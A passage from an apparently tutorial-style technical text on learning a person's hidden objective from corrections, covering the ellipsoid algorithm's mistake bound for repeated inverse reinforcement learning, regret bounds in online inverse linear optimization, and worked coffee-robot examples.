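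The person's score for an option is $(\theta_\star + R)^\top x$, which means multiplying each number in $x$ by its weight and adding up the results. If the agent picks $x$ and the best option is $x^\star$, the shortfall is

$$\ell = (\theta_\star + R)^\top (x^\star - x).$$

A whole task thus becomes one choice from a list of vectors. The agent doesn't have to write out the list, because it can find the best policy for a given reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The limit on mistakes depends only on $d$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, not on the length of the list.

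### The ellipsoid algorithm

The agent keeps a region of candidate objectives. At first, each weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the candidates form a cube. The agent replaces this cube with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, which is a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$. To store an ellipsoid, the agent needs only a centre $c$ and a $d \times d$ matrix $Q$, however many corrections it has received. The region consists of all $\theta$ for which $(\theta - c)^\top Q^{-1} (\theta - c) \leq 1$.

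1. A task arrives with its options and its task reward $R$.
2. The agent acts as if the centre were the true objective and picks the option with the highest value of $(c + R)^\top x$. The published pseudocode leaves out $R$ at this point, but the proof requires it.
3. If the person accepts the result, the region stays as it is.
4. If the shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon$, the person demonstrates the best option $x^\star$. The agent computes the difference $\Delta = x^\star - x$ and discards every $\theta$ for which $(\theta - c)^\top \Delta < 0$. This cut goes through the centre, so it removes exactly half of the ellipsoid.
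5. The agent encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, again the smallest possible, and uses its centre for the next task.

For $d \geq 2$, *Convex Optimization* (2014), a monograph on optimization algorithms, derives the new ellipsoid in step 5:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{d+1}\,\frac{Q\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^\top Q \Delta}}, \qquad Q' = \frac{d^2}{d^2-1}\left(Q - \frac{2}{d+1}\,\frac{Q\Delta\Delta^\top Q}{\Delta^\top Q\Delta}\right).$$

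With two attributes, the first region is a circle of radius 1.41 around zero. Suppose the first correction shows that the weight of the first attribute is positive. The centre then moves 0.47 in that direction. The region's half-width falls from 1.41 to 0.94 for the first attribute but rises to 1.63 for the second, about which the agent has learned nothing. The agent uses an ellipsoid because it is easy to store, but the new ellipsoid contains some candidates that the agent had already excluded. Its area is only 23% smaller than the circle's, although the correction ruled out half of the circle.

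### A run with one attribute

With a single attribute, the region is an interval. Half of an interval is also an interval, so step 5 adds nothing back and the algorithm becomes binary search.

Suppose the robot can carry coffee over the laptop ($x = 1$) or around it ($x = 0$). Going over saves time, and the robot knows how many points $r$ the saved time is worth in each task. The owner's hidden weight for going over is −0.63, so her score is $r - 0.63$ for going over and 0 for going around. The robot estimates the score for going over as $r + c$. The tolerance is 0.1.

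| Task | $r$ | Centre $c$ | The robot goes | Owner's score for going over | Shortfall | Region afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | Over | −0.23 | 0.23, corrected | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.5 | Over | 0.17 | None | −1 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.5 | Over | −0.12 | 0.12, corrected | −1 to −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.70 | −0.75 | Around | 0.07 | 0.07, accepted | −1 to −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.74 | −0.75 | Around | 0.11 | 0.11, corrected | −0.75 to −0.5 |

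The centre is now −0.625, which is 0.005 from the owner's true weight, and the robot will make no more mistakes in tasks of this kind. It would have made at most four mistakes whatever the owner's weight was, because the fourth correction brings the centre to within 0.0625 of the true weight.

The robot could have learned faster from the owner's correction in task 1. The correction shows that her score for going over the laptop is below −0.1, and since $r$ is 0.4, her weight must be below −0.5. But the algorithm always cuts through the centre, so it excludes only the weights above 0. If it had cut at −0.5, the robot would have got task 3 right.

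### Why the mistakes run out

The proof begins with two inequalities. When the person corrects the agent, the best option beats the agent's by more than $\varepsilon$ on her own objective, so $(\theta_\star + R)^\top \Delta > \varepsilon$. The agent had picked its option because it scored at least as well at the centre, so $(c + R)^\top \Delta \leq 0$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first eliminates the task reward:

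$$(\theta_\star - c)^\top \Delta > \varepsilon.$$

The true objective is therefore always in the half that the agent keeps, at some distance from the cut. Any discarded candidate $\theta$ satisfies $(\theta - c)^\top \Delta < 0$, so $(\theta_\star - \theta)^\top \Delta > \varepsilon$. The absolute values of the entries in $\Delta$ add up to at most 2, because $\Delta$ is the difference of two vectors for which this sum is at most 1. At least one weight in $\theta$ must then differ from the true weight by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so the agent never discards a candidate whose weights are all within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth.

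Even if $\theta_\star$ is in a corner of the original cube, the protected candidates inside the cube include a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$. The region starts as a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$ and can never become smaller than this little ball. Meanwhile every mistake multiplies its volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, a standard result about ellipsoids. The volume of a ball is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so after $M$ mistakes

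$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)} \leq d \ln\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon/4}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad M \leq 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 10 attributes and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, whether the agent faces two thousand tasks or two billion. With 20 attributes and the same tolerance, it is about 4,357. Tightening the tolerance has a much smaller effect. Lowering it to 0.01 with 10 attributes raises the limit only to about 1,571. This last figure applies if the person tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 in the original attributes, because dividing each of the ten attributes by ten reduces that shortfall to 0.01.

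The limit doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen, so an agent might serve its owner well for years and then fail at an unfamiliar task. It also doesn't bound the total loss, because shortfalls just below $\varepsilon$ can add up indefinitely. For this reason, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, scored agents in a similar protocol by regret.

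### How many mistakes are unavoidable

A thousand corrections is more than most people would put up with. Some are due to the difficulty of the problem and the rest to the algorithm. Amin and colleagues measure how many are due to the problem by constructing an adversary that no agent can beat.

Suppose a house has a hallway and $d$ other rooms. In each task, the robot must choose between staying in the hallway, which is worth 0, and going to one particular room, which is worth that room's $\theta_\star + R$. The adversary cycles through the rooms, one per task. Each time, it sets the task reward $R$ so that, given everything the robot has learned, going to the room is equally likely to be worth more or less than 0.

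*Lectures on optimization* (2026) uses a similar adversary against algorithms that make no random choices. The adversary can wait for each choice and then declare it wrong, without fixing the right answer in advance, as long as some answer still fits everything it has said. This doesn't work against an agent that makes random choices, so Amin and colleagues draw each room's value at random between −1 and 1 before the first task. The robot then has roughly an even chance of being wrong in every task, and each answer roughly halves the range of possible values for one room. It makes about $d/2$ mistakes per round for about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, so the expected number of mistakes is at least of order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The agent in the previous section avoided the factor $d$ because it designed its own tasks and could ask about all the rooms at once.

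With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the full calculation gives a lower bound of only 5 mistakes on average, far below the upper bound of 1,065. Much of the gap is due to the ellipsoids. With ten attributes, enclosing the remaining half in a new ellipsoid adds back so much volume that each correction shrinks the region by less than 5%. The agent could instead keep the exact region and act on its centre of gravity. *Lectures on optimization* cites a lemma by Grünbaum that any cut through the centre of gravity removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37%, however many attributes there are. Using this lemma in the proof above lowers the upper bound to about 80 mistakes. In general, the bound becomes of order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as the lower bound.

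However, the exact region gets more complicated with every correction, and its centre of gravity is very hard to find. *Convex Optimization* describes a compromise by Vaidya that solves the general search problem in order $d \log d$ steps with manageable computation. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, also get close to the lower bound with an efficient algorithm, but for an easier problem. Their agent has to guess the value of a given combination of the hidden weights, so it knows the question before it answers. In repeated IRL, the agent doesn't find out which two options it should have compared until the person demonstrates the better one.

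*Convex Optimization* says the ellipsoid method is "almost never used in practice", because it shrinks the region at nearly the same slow rate on easy problems as on hard ones. An experiment by Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, supports this. They extended the algorithm to objectives that depend on a known context. For example, an ambulance should go fast and may leave the road, while a bus should put safety first. They tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway, where an expert demonstrated good driving only when the car's policy fell short by more than the tolerance. All the methods eventually matched the expert's driving, but two that improved their estimate in small steps needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method. One likely reason is that they could reuse old demonstrations, while the ellipsoid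 method used each one only once.

### When no mistake is possible any more

Once no possible task could lead the agent into another mistake, however it breaks ties between equally good options, its estimate of every weight is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth (Proposition 2 of Amin and colleagues).

The proof constructs a task on which any agent that doesn't meet this standard can make a mistake. Suppose the weight of attribute $j$ is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. If the task reward is $R = -c$, the agent gives every option a score of 0. Suppose it must choose between an option with no attributes and one with only attribute $j$. The person scores the first at 0 and the second at $\theta_\star(j) - c(j)$, which is either above $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$. One option is therefore worse than the other by more than the tolerance, and the agent may pick it because it scores them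 equally. After the first correction in the coffee example, the centre was −0.5 and the truth −0.63. A task with $r = 0.5$ would have left the robot indifferent, but going over the laptop would have been worse for the owner by 0.13.

The agent cannot use this result to decide when it has learned enough. If the owner hasn't corrected it for a month, it may have found her objective, or she may have given it only easy tasks. A lack of corrections therefore doesn't show that she can stop supervising.

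### Learning from single runs

So far the person has judged and demonstrated whole policies. In reality, she sees the agent carry out a task once and shows it once how to do better. Because chance affects how a single attempt turns out, the result may not reflect how good the policy is.

Amin and colleagues therefore have the person judge each action instead of the overall result. Let $V^\star(s)$ be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state $s$, and $Q^\star(s,a)$ the highest obtainable from $s$ if the first action is $a$. An action counts as a mistake if $Q^\star(s,a) < V^\star(s) - \varepsilon$. Any policy that takes such an action in $s$ is more than $\varepsilon$ worse from there on than the best policy, so the earlier proof applies if we treat the rest of the run as a new task that starts in $s$.

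The person also has to start her demonstration in $s$. One reason, given earlier, is that a run from the beginning might never reach $s$. The other is a selection effect. Suppose the robot makes its mistake in the study, which it reaches only when the lift comes at once. The owner then corrects only runs in which the robot didn't have to wait. If she starts again from the beginning and has to wait for the lift, her run may score worse than the robot's, even though only the robot made a mistake.

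A single demonstration can still mislead the agent. If the owner takes a lift that is usually fast but waits five minutes for it this time, the agent might conclude that she likes waiting and discard her true objective. The algorithm therefore collects a batch of mistakes, averages the differences between the person's behaviour and the agent's, and makes one cut for the whole batch. To be reliable, the batches must grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With high probability, the total number of mistakes is then at most of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

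This guarantee is much weaker, because making the tolerance ten times stricter now multiplies the limit by about a hundred instead of raising it by about half. The robot may also repeat the same mistake until it has enough demonstrations to complete a batch, since the centre doesn't move before then. Belogolovsky and colleagues found that, in theory, the ellipsoid method needs far fewer demonstrations than its rivals when the expert reveals whole policies. They found no such advantage with single runs, where all the methods they analysed need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. They also showed that a batch may combine demonstrations from several experts, as long as the experts' objectives are nearly the same.

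### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on mistakes assumes that the person notices every mistake and corrects it optimally, that the agent knows the task reward and the relevant attributes, and that the objective never changes.

If the person overlooks a mistake, the algorithm misses a chance to learn but isn't misled, because it draws no conclusions from her silence. The proven limit applies to corrections rather than mistakes. In the example with ten attributes, a person who noticed a random half of the mistakes would still make at most 1,065 corrections, but the agent could be expected to make up to twice that many mistakes. Somebody still has to watch every task. Belogolovsky and colleagues did not try the ellipsoid method on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because an expert may not be available to monitor the agent, while there are plenty of hospital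 records to learn from.

The demonstration doesn't have to be optimal either, because the proof requires only that it beat the agent's choice by more than $\varepsilon$. If the person can guarantee an improvement of only $\varepsilon/2$, we replace $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/2$ in the formula, and the limit on corrections rises from 1,065 to about 1,217. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires only that the expert's choice be at least as good as the agent's. For robots, *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) cuts the region of candidates in a similar way and requires only that the person push in a direction that improves the movement, however hard she pushes. Half of all possible corrections meet this condition. If a correction makes things worse, the cut can remove the true objective. *Learning to Answer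 from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) guards against this by giving less weight to candidates that disagree with a demonstration instead of discarding them.

An agent that is wrong about the task reward can draw a false conclusion from a good correction. Suppose that after task 3 in the coffee example, when the centre is −0.75, the robot thinks the time saved is worth 0.8 and so goes over the laptop. The owner is in no hurry and the time is worth only 0.4 to her, so she corrects the robot. The robot concludes that her weight is below −0.75, which rules out the true value of −0.63. In the proof, the task reward cancels only because the agent and the person use the same one. Small errors do little harm. If every component of $R$ is within $\varepsilon/4$ of the person's, the true objective keeps at least half of its distance from the cut, and the limit again rises to about 1,217. Larger errors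 seem likely in a household, where people seldom tell a robot how much of a hurry they are in.

The agent must also have the right attributes, since otherwise no candidate in the region may explain what the person does.

The algorithm cannot recover from a lasting change in what the owner wants. At the end of the coffee example, the robot has narrowed her weight to between −0.75 and −0.5. Suppose she then buys a waterproof laptop and her weight rises to −0.1. Whenever the time saved is worth 0.4, she now wants the robot to go over the laptop, but it goes around. Her corrections move the centre of the range towards −0.5 but never past it, because the robot discarded all the higher values in task 3. It will keep making the same mistake in every such task, however often she corrects it.

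## Limiting the total loss

The limit on mistakes doesn't count shortfalls below the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and a robot delivers 10,000 cups of coffee, each time by a route 0.09 points worse than the one its owner would have chosen. The robot makes no mistakes but loses 900 points in total. A second robot takes the best route 9,997 times and loses one point on each of the other three trips, so it makes three mistakes but loses only 3 points in total.

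Regret measures this total. If the agent picks option $x_t$ in task $t$ and the person would have picked $x_t^\star$, the regret after $T$ tasks is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta_\star^\top (x_t^\star - x_t).$$

Researchers try to limit regret in a protocol called online inverse linear optimization or contextual recommendation. In each task, the agent picks from a set of options with $d$ attributes each, and the person then shows which one she would have picked. Gollapudi and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that recommends a route and then observes which route the driver takes. The person reveals her choice after every task, not only after a mistake as in repeated IRL, but she still never tells the agent how much worse its choice was. By convention, the weight vector $\theta_\star$ and every option have length at most 1, so the agent can lose at most 2 points in a single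 task.

A limit on regret also limits the number of mistakes above any given size, because a total of $B$ points leaves room for fewer than $B/\varepsilon$ shortfalls above $\varepsilon$. It doesn't limit the total number of mistakes, since shortfalls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can continue forever and still add up to only 1 point. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) limits both regret and the total number of mistakes when the options consist of whole numbers within a fixed range, such as quantities of goods. The result also requires non-negative weights that add up to 1, and a single best option every time.

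*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) proves the best bound for arbitrary options, showing that an agent can keep its total regret below $12.75\sqrt{d}$ however many tasks it faces. With $d = 100$ attributes, the total stays below 127.5 points.

### From choices to a guessing game

Most of the algorithms for this problem play a simpler game, which Gollapudi and colleagues introduced. The objective $\theta_\star$ is a hidden point and the agent's estimate $p_t$ is a guess at it. After each guess, an adversary names a direction $v_t$ of length 1 in which the hidden point lies at least as far along as the guess. The agent's loss is the distance by which the hidden point is ahead in that direction:

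$$r_t = (\theta_\star - p_t)^\top v_t \geq 0.$$

This is called a cutting-plane game because each answer cuts away the part of space behind the guess. The agent turns a task into a round of the game as follows.

1. It picks the option $x_t$ that is best under its estimate $p_t$.
2. If the person picks the same option, the task has cost nothing and the agent skips the round.
3. Otherwise the agent computes the difference $\Delta_t = x_t^\star - x_t$ and treats its direction, $v_t = \Delta_t / \lVert\Delta_t\rVert$, as the adversary's answer.
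4. It uses this answer to choose its next guess.

As in the proof for the ellipsoid algorithm, the person's option is at least as good under her objective ($\theta_\star^\top \Delta_t \geq 0$) and the agent's under its estimate ($p_t^\top \Delta_t \leq 0$), so

$$(\theta_\star - p_t)^\top \Delta_t \;\geq\; \theta_\star^\top \Delta_t \;\geq\; 0.$$

The direction is therefore a legal answer. The left-hand side is $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\, r_t$, and two options of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so the shortfall in the task is at most $2r_t$. The agent's regret is then at most twice its total loss in the game, so limiting the loss also limits the regret.

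For example, suppose the attributes are speed and clearance from the laptop. The robot can take a fast route over the laptop, (1, 0), or a slower one around it, (0.2, 0.9). The owner's weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the robot's estimate is (0.8, 0). The robot goes over the laptop because it scores that route at 0.8 and the slower one at 0.16. The owner scores them at 0.6 and 0.84, so she shows the robot the slower route, and the shortfall is 0.24. The difference between the routes is (−0.8, 0.9), which has length 1.20. The loss in the game is 0.73, so the guarantee limits the shortfall to 1.46. The real loss can be much smaller than the loss in the game, but it is never more than twice as large.

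Gollapudi and colleagues found that ordinary cutting-plane methods, such as the ellipsoid algorithm, may not keep the total loss low. These methods soon obtain an answer that passes close to the hidden point, but they don't guarantee that later answers will be as close. They reduce the volume of the region where the point may be, but a region with almost no volume can still be long. If the region is a needle of length 1 and the agent guesses its middle, an answer that points along the needle can still add 0.5 to the total loss.

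### Removing the number of tasks from the bound

The simplest strategy is to move the guess a short distance $\alpha$ in the direction of each answer. The squared distance to the hidden point then changes as follows:

$$\lVert p_{t+1} - \theta_\star\rVert^2 = \lVert p_t - \theta_\star\rVert^2 - 2\alpha r_t + \alpha^2.$$

A large loss brings the guess much closer, while the last term accounts for overshooting. The guess starts at zero, so the squared distance is at most 1 at first, and it can never be negative. Adding up $T$ rounds gives $2\alpha \sum r_t \leq 1 + \alpha^2 T$, and with $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{T}$ the total loss in the game is at most $\sqrt{T}$. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, who first studied the problem in this online form in 2017, obtained a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ with essentially the same method. The average loss per task goes to zero, but the bound on the total grows without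 limit. After a million tasks, this calculation allows a regret of 2,000 points.

A bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible for online linear problems in general. But Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that the person's choices are more informative here, because they are all optimal for the same fixed objective. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, were the first to exploit this, with a bound of order $d^4 \log T$. Their agent keeps the set of objectives that fit all the choices so far. They show that if the agent acted on the direction at the centre of this set, an adversary could cause a substantial loss in every task while revealing almost nothing new. They therefore enclose the set in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and act on an adjusted centre, so that every task with a substantial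 loss must also be informative. The agent doesn't update the cone after tasks in which it was nearly right, because doing so could make the cone too thin.

Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the bound to order $d \log T$. They pad the set of remaining objectives by $1/T$ on every side and guess the centre of gravity of the padded set. Whenever the set is wide in the direction of the answer, the answer removes at least a tenth of the padded volume. This can happen only about $d \log T$ times, since the padding never disappears. When the set is narrow in that direction, the loss is of order $d/T$, so these rounds add only order $d$ in total. With a different centre and an analysis that covers paddings of every width, they also obtained the first bound that does not depend on $T$. It is of order $d^{2(d+1)}$, which is $10^{22}$ for 10 attributes.

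Both of these approaches have to store a growing list of constraints. Sakaue and colleagues obtained $d \log T$ with a method whose memory and computation per task don't grow. It uses online Newton steps, which differ from the simple steps above in that the agent keeps a $d \times d$ matrix of the directions in which it has already been corrected and moves less in those directions. The proof uses the fact that losses in the game are never negative. If no loss $r_t$ exceeds $B$, then $r_t^2 \leq B r_t$, so the sum of the squared losses is at most $B$ times the total loss. The standard analysis of Newton steps bounds the total loss by a term of order $d \log T$ plus a small multiple of this sum. With the right step size, the second term is at most a fifth of the total loss, so subtracting it from both sides leaves a bound of order $d \log T$.

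*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, February 2026) lists a bound that is independent of $T$ and polynomial in $d$ as an open problem. It gives such a bound only for options with a special exchange structure, such as all the ways of choosing three items out of ten. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) solves the general problem with a bound of order $d$, by taking a vote among many candidate objectives.

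For each of the accuracy levels 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent makes a finite list of candidate objectives, finer at each level. Each candidate votes for every option that is close enough to the best under that candidate, and the agent picks the option with the largest weight of votes. When the person shows her choice, the agent deletes the candidates that didn't vote for it and doubles the weight of those that voted for it but not for the agent's own choice. The total weight never increases, because the agent's option had at least as much weight behind it as the person's. But at every level, some candidate is so close to the true objective that the agent never deletes it. Its weight doubles whenever the shortfall exceeds that level, and since its weight can't exceed the total, the number of such shortfalls is limited.

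The argument uses the limit on the number of shortfalls to limit their total. Each time the threshold is halved, the limit on the number of shortfalls above it rises by only about $d$, and the added shortfalls are at most half as large as those added the time before. The total is therefore of order $d + d/2 + d/4 + \dots$, which is finite even though the number of errors may not be. But the vote requires on the order of $T^d$ candidates, and the winner need not be the best option under any single objective, so the agent has no estimate of what the person wants.

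In September, Cai and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $d$ for a method that needs little computation and gives an explicit estimate. In the same month, Sakaue (2026) reached order $\sqrt{d}$ in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. This method replaces the lists of candidates with matrices that compare every pair of options. The agent draws an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option beats the draw on average. The expected regret is at most $2^{21}\sqrt{d}$ (about two million times $\sqrt{d}$), which improves on the bound of Cai and colleagues only if there are more than ten billion attributes. The method also has no known polynomial limit on its running time. Gupta and colleagues removed both drawbacks in October.

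| Work | Order of the regret | Computation per task as $T$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | $\sqrt{T}$ | Constant |
| Besbes and colleagues, 2021 | $d^4 \log T$ | Polynomial |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | $d \log T$, or $\exp(O(d \log d))$ | Polynomial |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | $d \log T$ | Constant |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | $d$ | About $T^d$ |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | $d$ | Constant |
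| Sakaue, September 2026 | $\sqrt{d}$ | No polynomial limit known |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | $\sqrt{d}$ | Polynomial |

AI systems found both the last proof and the one by Cai and colleagues. Cogentic, which uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the bound of order $d$ from a single prompt. Colosseum, which uses Gemini 4, produced the efficient bound of order $\sqrt{d}$, and a computer has checked the proof in the language Lean.

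### Stretching distances

Cai et al. and Gupta et al. both use a *metric*, a matrix $H$ that determines how far each answer moves the guess. Each answer moves it by $\alpha H^{-1} v_t$. $H$ starts as the identity matrix, so the guess at first moves equally easily in every direction. After each answer, the agent adds a multiple $\gamma_t$ of the matrix $v_t v_t^\top$ to $H$. This stretches distances along $v_t$, so the next step in that direction is shorter. If $H$ has reached 4 for the first attribute and is still 1 for the second, an answer about the first attribute moves the guess a quarter as far as one about the second.

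The proof tracks the squared distance to the hidden point, measured with $H$. Each move subtracts $2\alpha r_t$ from this distance and adds an overshooting term $\alpha^2 s_t^2$, where $s_t^2 = v_t^\top H^{-1} v_t$. In the simple method this term was $\alpha^2$ at every move, so the bound depended on $T$. Now the term shrinks as the directions repeat, and the sum of the $s_t^2$ can stay finite however long the agent works.

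However, stretching also increases the squared distance, because the guess is still some distance from the hidden point along $v_t$. A stretch of weight $\gamma_t$ adds $\gamma_t$ times the square of this gap. Cai and colleagues never undo a stretch, so they have to keep each one small enough that the move always offsets the increase. They use weights of $\tau/s_t$ with $\tau = 1/(6d)$. With weights this small, the sum of the $s_t^2$ may reach $24d^2$, and the agent must take steps of only about $1/(3.5d)$ to limit the effect of overshooting. Its total loss in the game is then at most $6\sqrt{3}\,d$, or about $10.4d$.

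Short steps can make the total loss large even when every correction is the same. Suppose there are 100 attributes, the hidden point is at distance 1 along the first attribute, and the adversary answers with that direction every time. At 1/346 per step, the guess needs at least 346 rounds to reach the hidden point. The agent loses at least 0.5 in each of the first 173 rounds, for a total of more than 86.

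Gupta and colleagues take steps of $\alpha = 1/(3\sqrt{d})$, which is 1/30 for 100 attributes. To limit the loss from overshooting, they need much heavier stretches, with $\gamma_t = 1/(8s_t^2)$. If these were permanent, the guess would get stuck. In the same example, every stretch would multiply $H$ along the first attribute by 9/8, so every step would be 8/9 as long as the one before. All the steps together would cover at most 0.3, so the agent would lose at least 0.7 points in every round.

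### Undoing a stretch

Gupta and colleagues therefore remove a stretch once the guess has moved far enough from its position when the agent made the stretch. Each stretch applies only within a slab, the set of points within $4\alpha s_t^2$ of that position along $v_t$. A round runs as follows.

1. The agent receives the answer $v_t$ and moves its guess along $H^{-1}v_t$.
2. If the guess reaches the edge of a slab before the move is complete, the agent removes the corresponding stretch from $H$. The guess then continues in the direction given by the new $H$.
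3. At the end of the move, the agent adds a stretch along $v_t$, with a slab centred on the new guess.

In the example with 100 attributes, the guess reaches the edge of the first slab in round 7, at a distance of 0.167 from the start. It then leaves more slabs behind, so stretches no longer accumulate until it stops. The total loss in the game stays below 64 points.

Removing a stretch also refunds its price. Let $g$ be the gap along $v_t$ when the agent makes the stretch, and $m$ the distance the guess has moved towards the hidden point along $v_t$ by the time it removes the stretch. The stretch added $\gamma_t g^2$ to the squared distance, and its removal subtracts $\gamma_t (g-m)^2$. The net price is

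$$\gamma_t g^2 - \gamma_t (g-m)^2 = \gamma_t\,(2mg - m^2).$$

The term $g^2$, which for a large gap could exceed anything the agent gained from the move, has cancelled. The remainder grows only in proportion to the gap. The slab's width ensures that the loss-dependent part is at most $\alpha r_t$, half of what the agent gained, and that the other terms offset the overshooting cost. These two conditions are why the agent has to remove the stretch exactly at the edge of the slab. If it did so earlier, the other terms might not offset the overshooting cost, and if it did so later, the loss-dependent part could exceed $\alpha r_t$.

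Some stretches are never removed, but the sum of their $s_t^2$ is at most $9d$. To show this, Gupta and colleagues add up the diagonal entries of $H^{-1}$, counting only these surviving stretches. The sum starts at $d$, can't fall below zero, and drops by at least $s_t^2/9$ with each stretch. The whole account then comes to

$$\alpha \sum_t r_t \;\leq\; 1 + \tfrac{9}{8}\,\alpha^2 \cdot 9d \;=\; \tfrac{17}{8}.$$

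Dividing by $\alpha$ gives a total loss of at most $6.375\sqrt{d}$ in the game, and the reduction doubles this to $12.75\sqrt{d}$. With 100 attributes, regret is at most about 2,078 points with permanent stretches and at most 127.5 with removable ones.

The computation is heavier because the agent has to track all the active stretches. A variant that skips very small stretches needs on the order of $d^2 \log T$ operations per task on average, compared with $d^2$ for Cai and colleagues' method. No one yet knows whether an agent can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{d}$ with computation that doesn't depend on $T$.

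### The loss no agent can avoid

No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{d}$ by more than a constant factor. The proof, which goes back to Sakaue and colleagues, uses an adversary that tosses a coin for each attribute to set its weight to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. In task $i$, the agent chooses between two options that have 1 and −1 of attribute $i$ and zero of every other attribute. Nothing in the earlier tasks depended on coin $i$, so the agent picks the wrong option with probability 1/2, and each error adds $2/\sqrt{d}$ to the loss. The expected loss is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$ per task, or $\sqrt{d}$ over the $d$ tasks. With 100 attributes, every agent loses at least 10 on average against this adversary, while the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues loses at most 127.5 against any adversary.

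More detailed feedback would hardly help. Cai and colleagues show that in the guessing game, the worst-case loss is still at least $\sqrt{d}$ even if the agent learns the size of its loss after each round. With this feedback, guessing the shortest weight vector that fits everything so far achieves exactly $\sqrt{d}$. The agent incurs this loss because it must act before it has seen anything about a new attribute.

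Knowing more about the objective in advance does help. The adversary above needs weights that can have either sign. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extends the removal of stretches to other sets of possible objectives. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so that each weight is an attribute's share of the person's concern, the regret grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

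### Comparing the two kinds of bound

Gupta and colleagues don't discuss repeated IRL, but a short calculation converts their bound into a limit on mistakes. In repeated IRL, the person chooses the best option under $\theta_\star + R$ and the agent the best under $p_t + R$. The known task reward $R$ cancels on the left-hand side, as it did in the proof for the ellipsoid algorithm:

$$(\theta_\star - p_t)^\top \Delta_t \;\geq\; (\theta_\star + R)^\top \Delta_t.$$

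The right-hand side is the shortfall, so the reduction still works. The agent sees the person's choice only after a mistake, but it can ignore tasks without a correction. The regret bound then applies to the sequence of corrected tasks.

Amin and colleagues also allow each weight to be between −1 and 1, so the weight vector can have a length of up to $\sqrt{d}$ instead of 1. The bound on the total loss is proportional to this length, so it becomes $12.75d$. Since each mistake adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the total loss, there can be at most $12.75d/\varepsilon$ mistakes, compared with the ellipsoid algorithm's limit of $2d(d+1)\ln(4\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon)$.

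| Attributes | Tolerance | Limit from the ellipsoid algorithm | Limit from the regret bound | Limit from the centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,065 | 1,275 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 121,028 | 12,750 | 804 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 12,750 | 131 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 167,540 | 127,500 | 1,306 |

The regret bound gives a smaller limit than the ellipsoid algorithm when there are many attributes, because it grows with $d$ instead of roughly $d^2$. When the tolerance is strict, the ellipsoid algorithm's limit is smaller, because it grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The regret bound gives the smaller limit for 12 or more attributes at a tolerance of 0.1, and for 78 or more at 0.01. Acting on the exact region's centre of gravity gives by far the lowest limit in all four cases, but that point is very hard to compute.

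The bound on mistakes derived from the regret bound is loose, since it assumes that every mistake only just exceeds the tolerance. If each mistake loses a full point, the agent can make at most 127 of them with 10 attributes, whatever the tolerance. But the regret bound covers only tasks after which the person reveals her choice, so it doesn't limit the total shortfall she lets pass.

Low regret doesn't guarantee that the agent knows the objective. The only guarantee about the estimate in Gupta and colleagues' proof is that it stays within 1.46 of $\theta_\star$ (a squared distance of at most 17/8). The agent's first guess, zero, was at most 1 away, so the theorem allows the estimate to end up further from $\theta_\star$ than it began.

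## Corrections that are imperfect or wrong

When the owner of the coffee robot pushes its arm away from the laptop, she may stop as soon as she is no longer worried about the cup, even though a wider detour would be better. She may also misjudge the distance and push the cup to the edge of the table, where it is in more danger than before. The robot detects a push in both cases and cannot distinguish between them.

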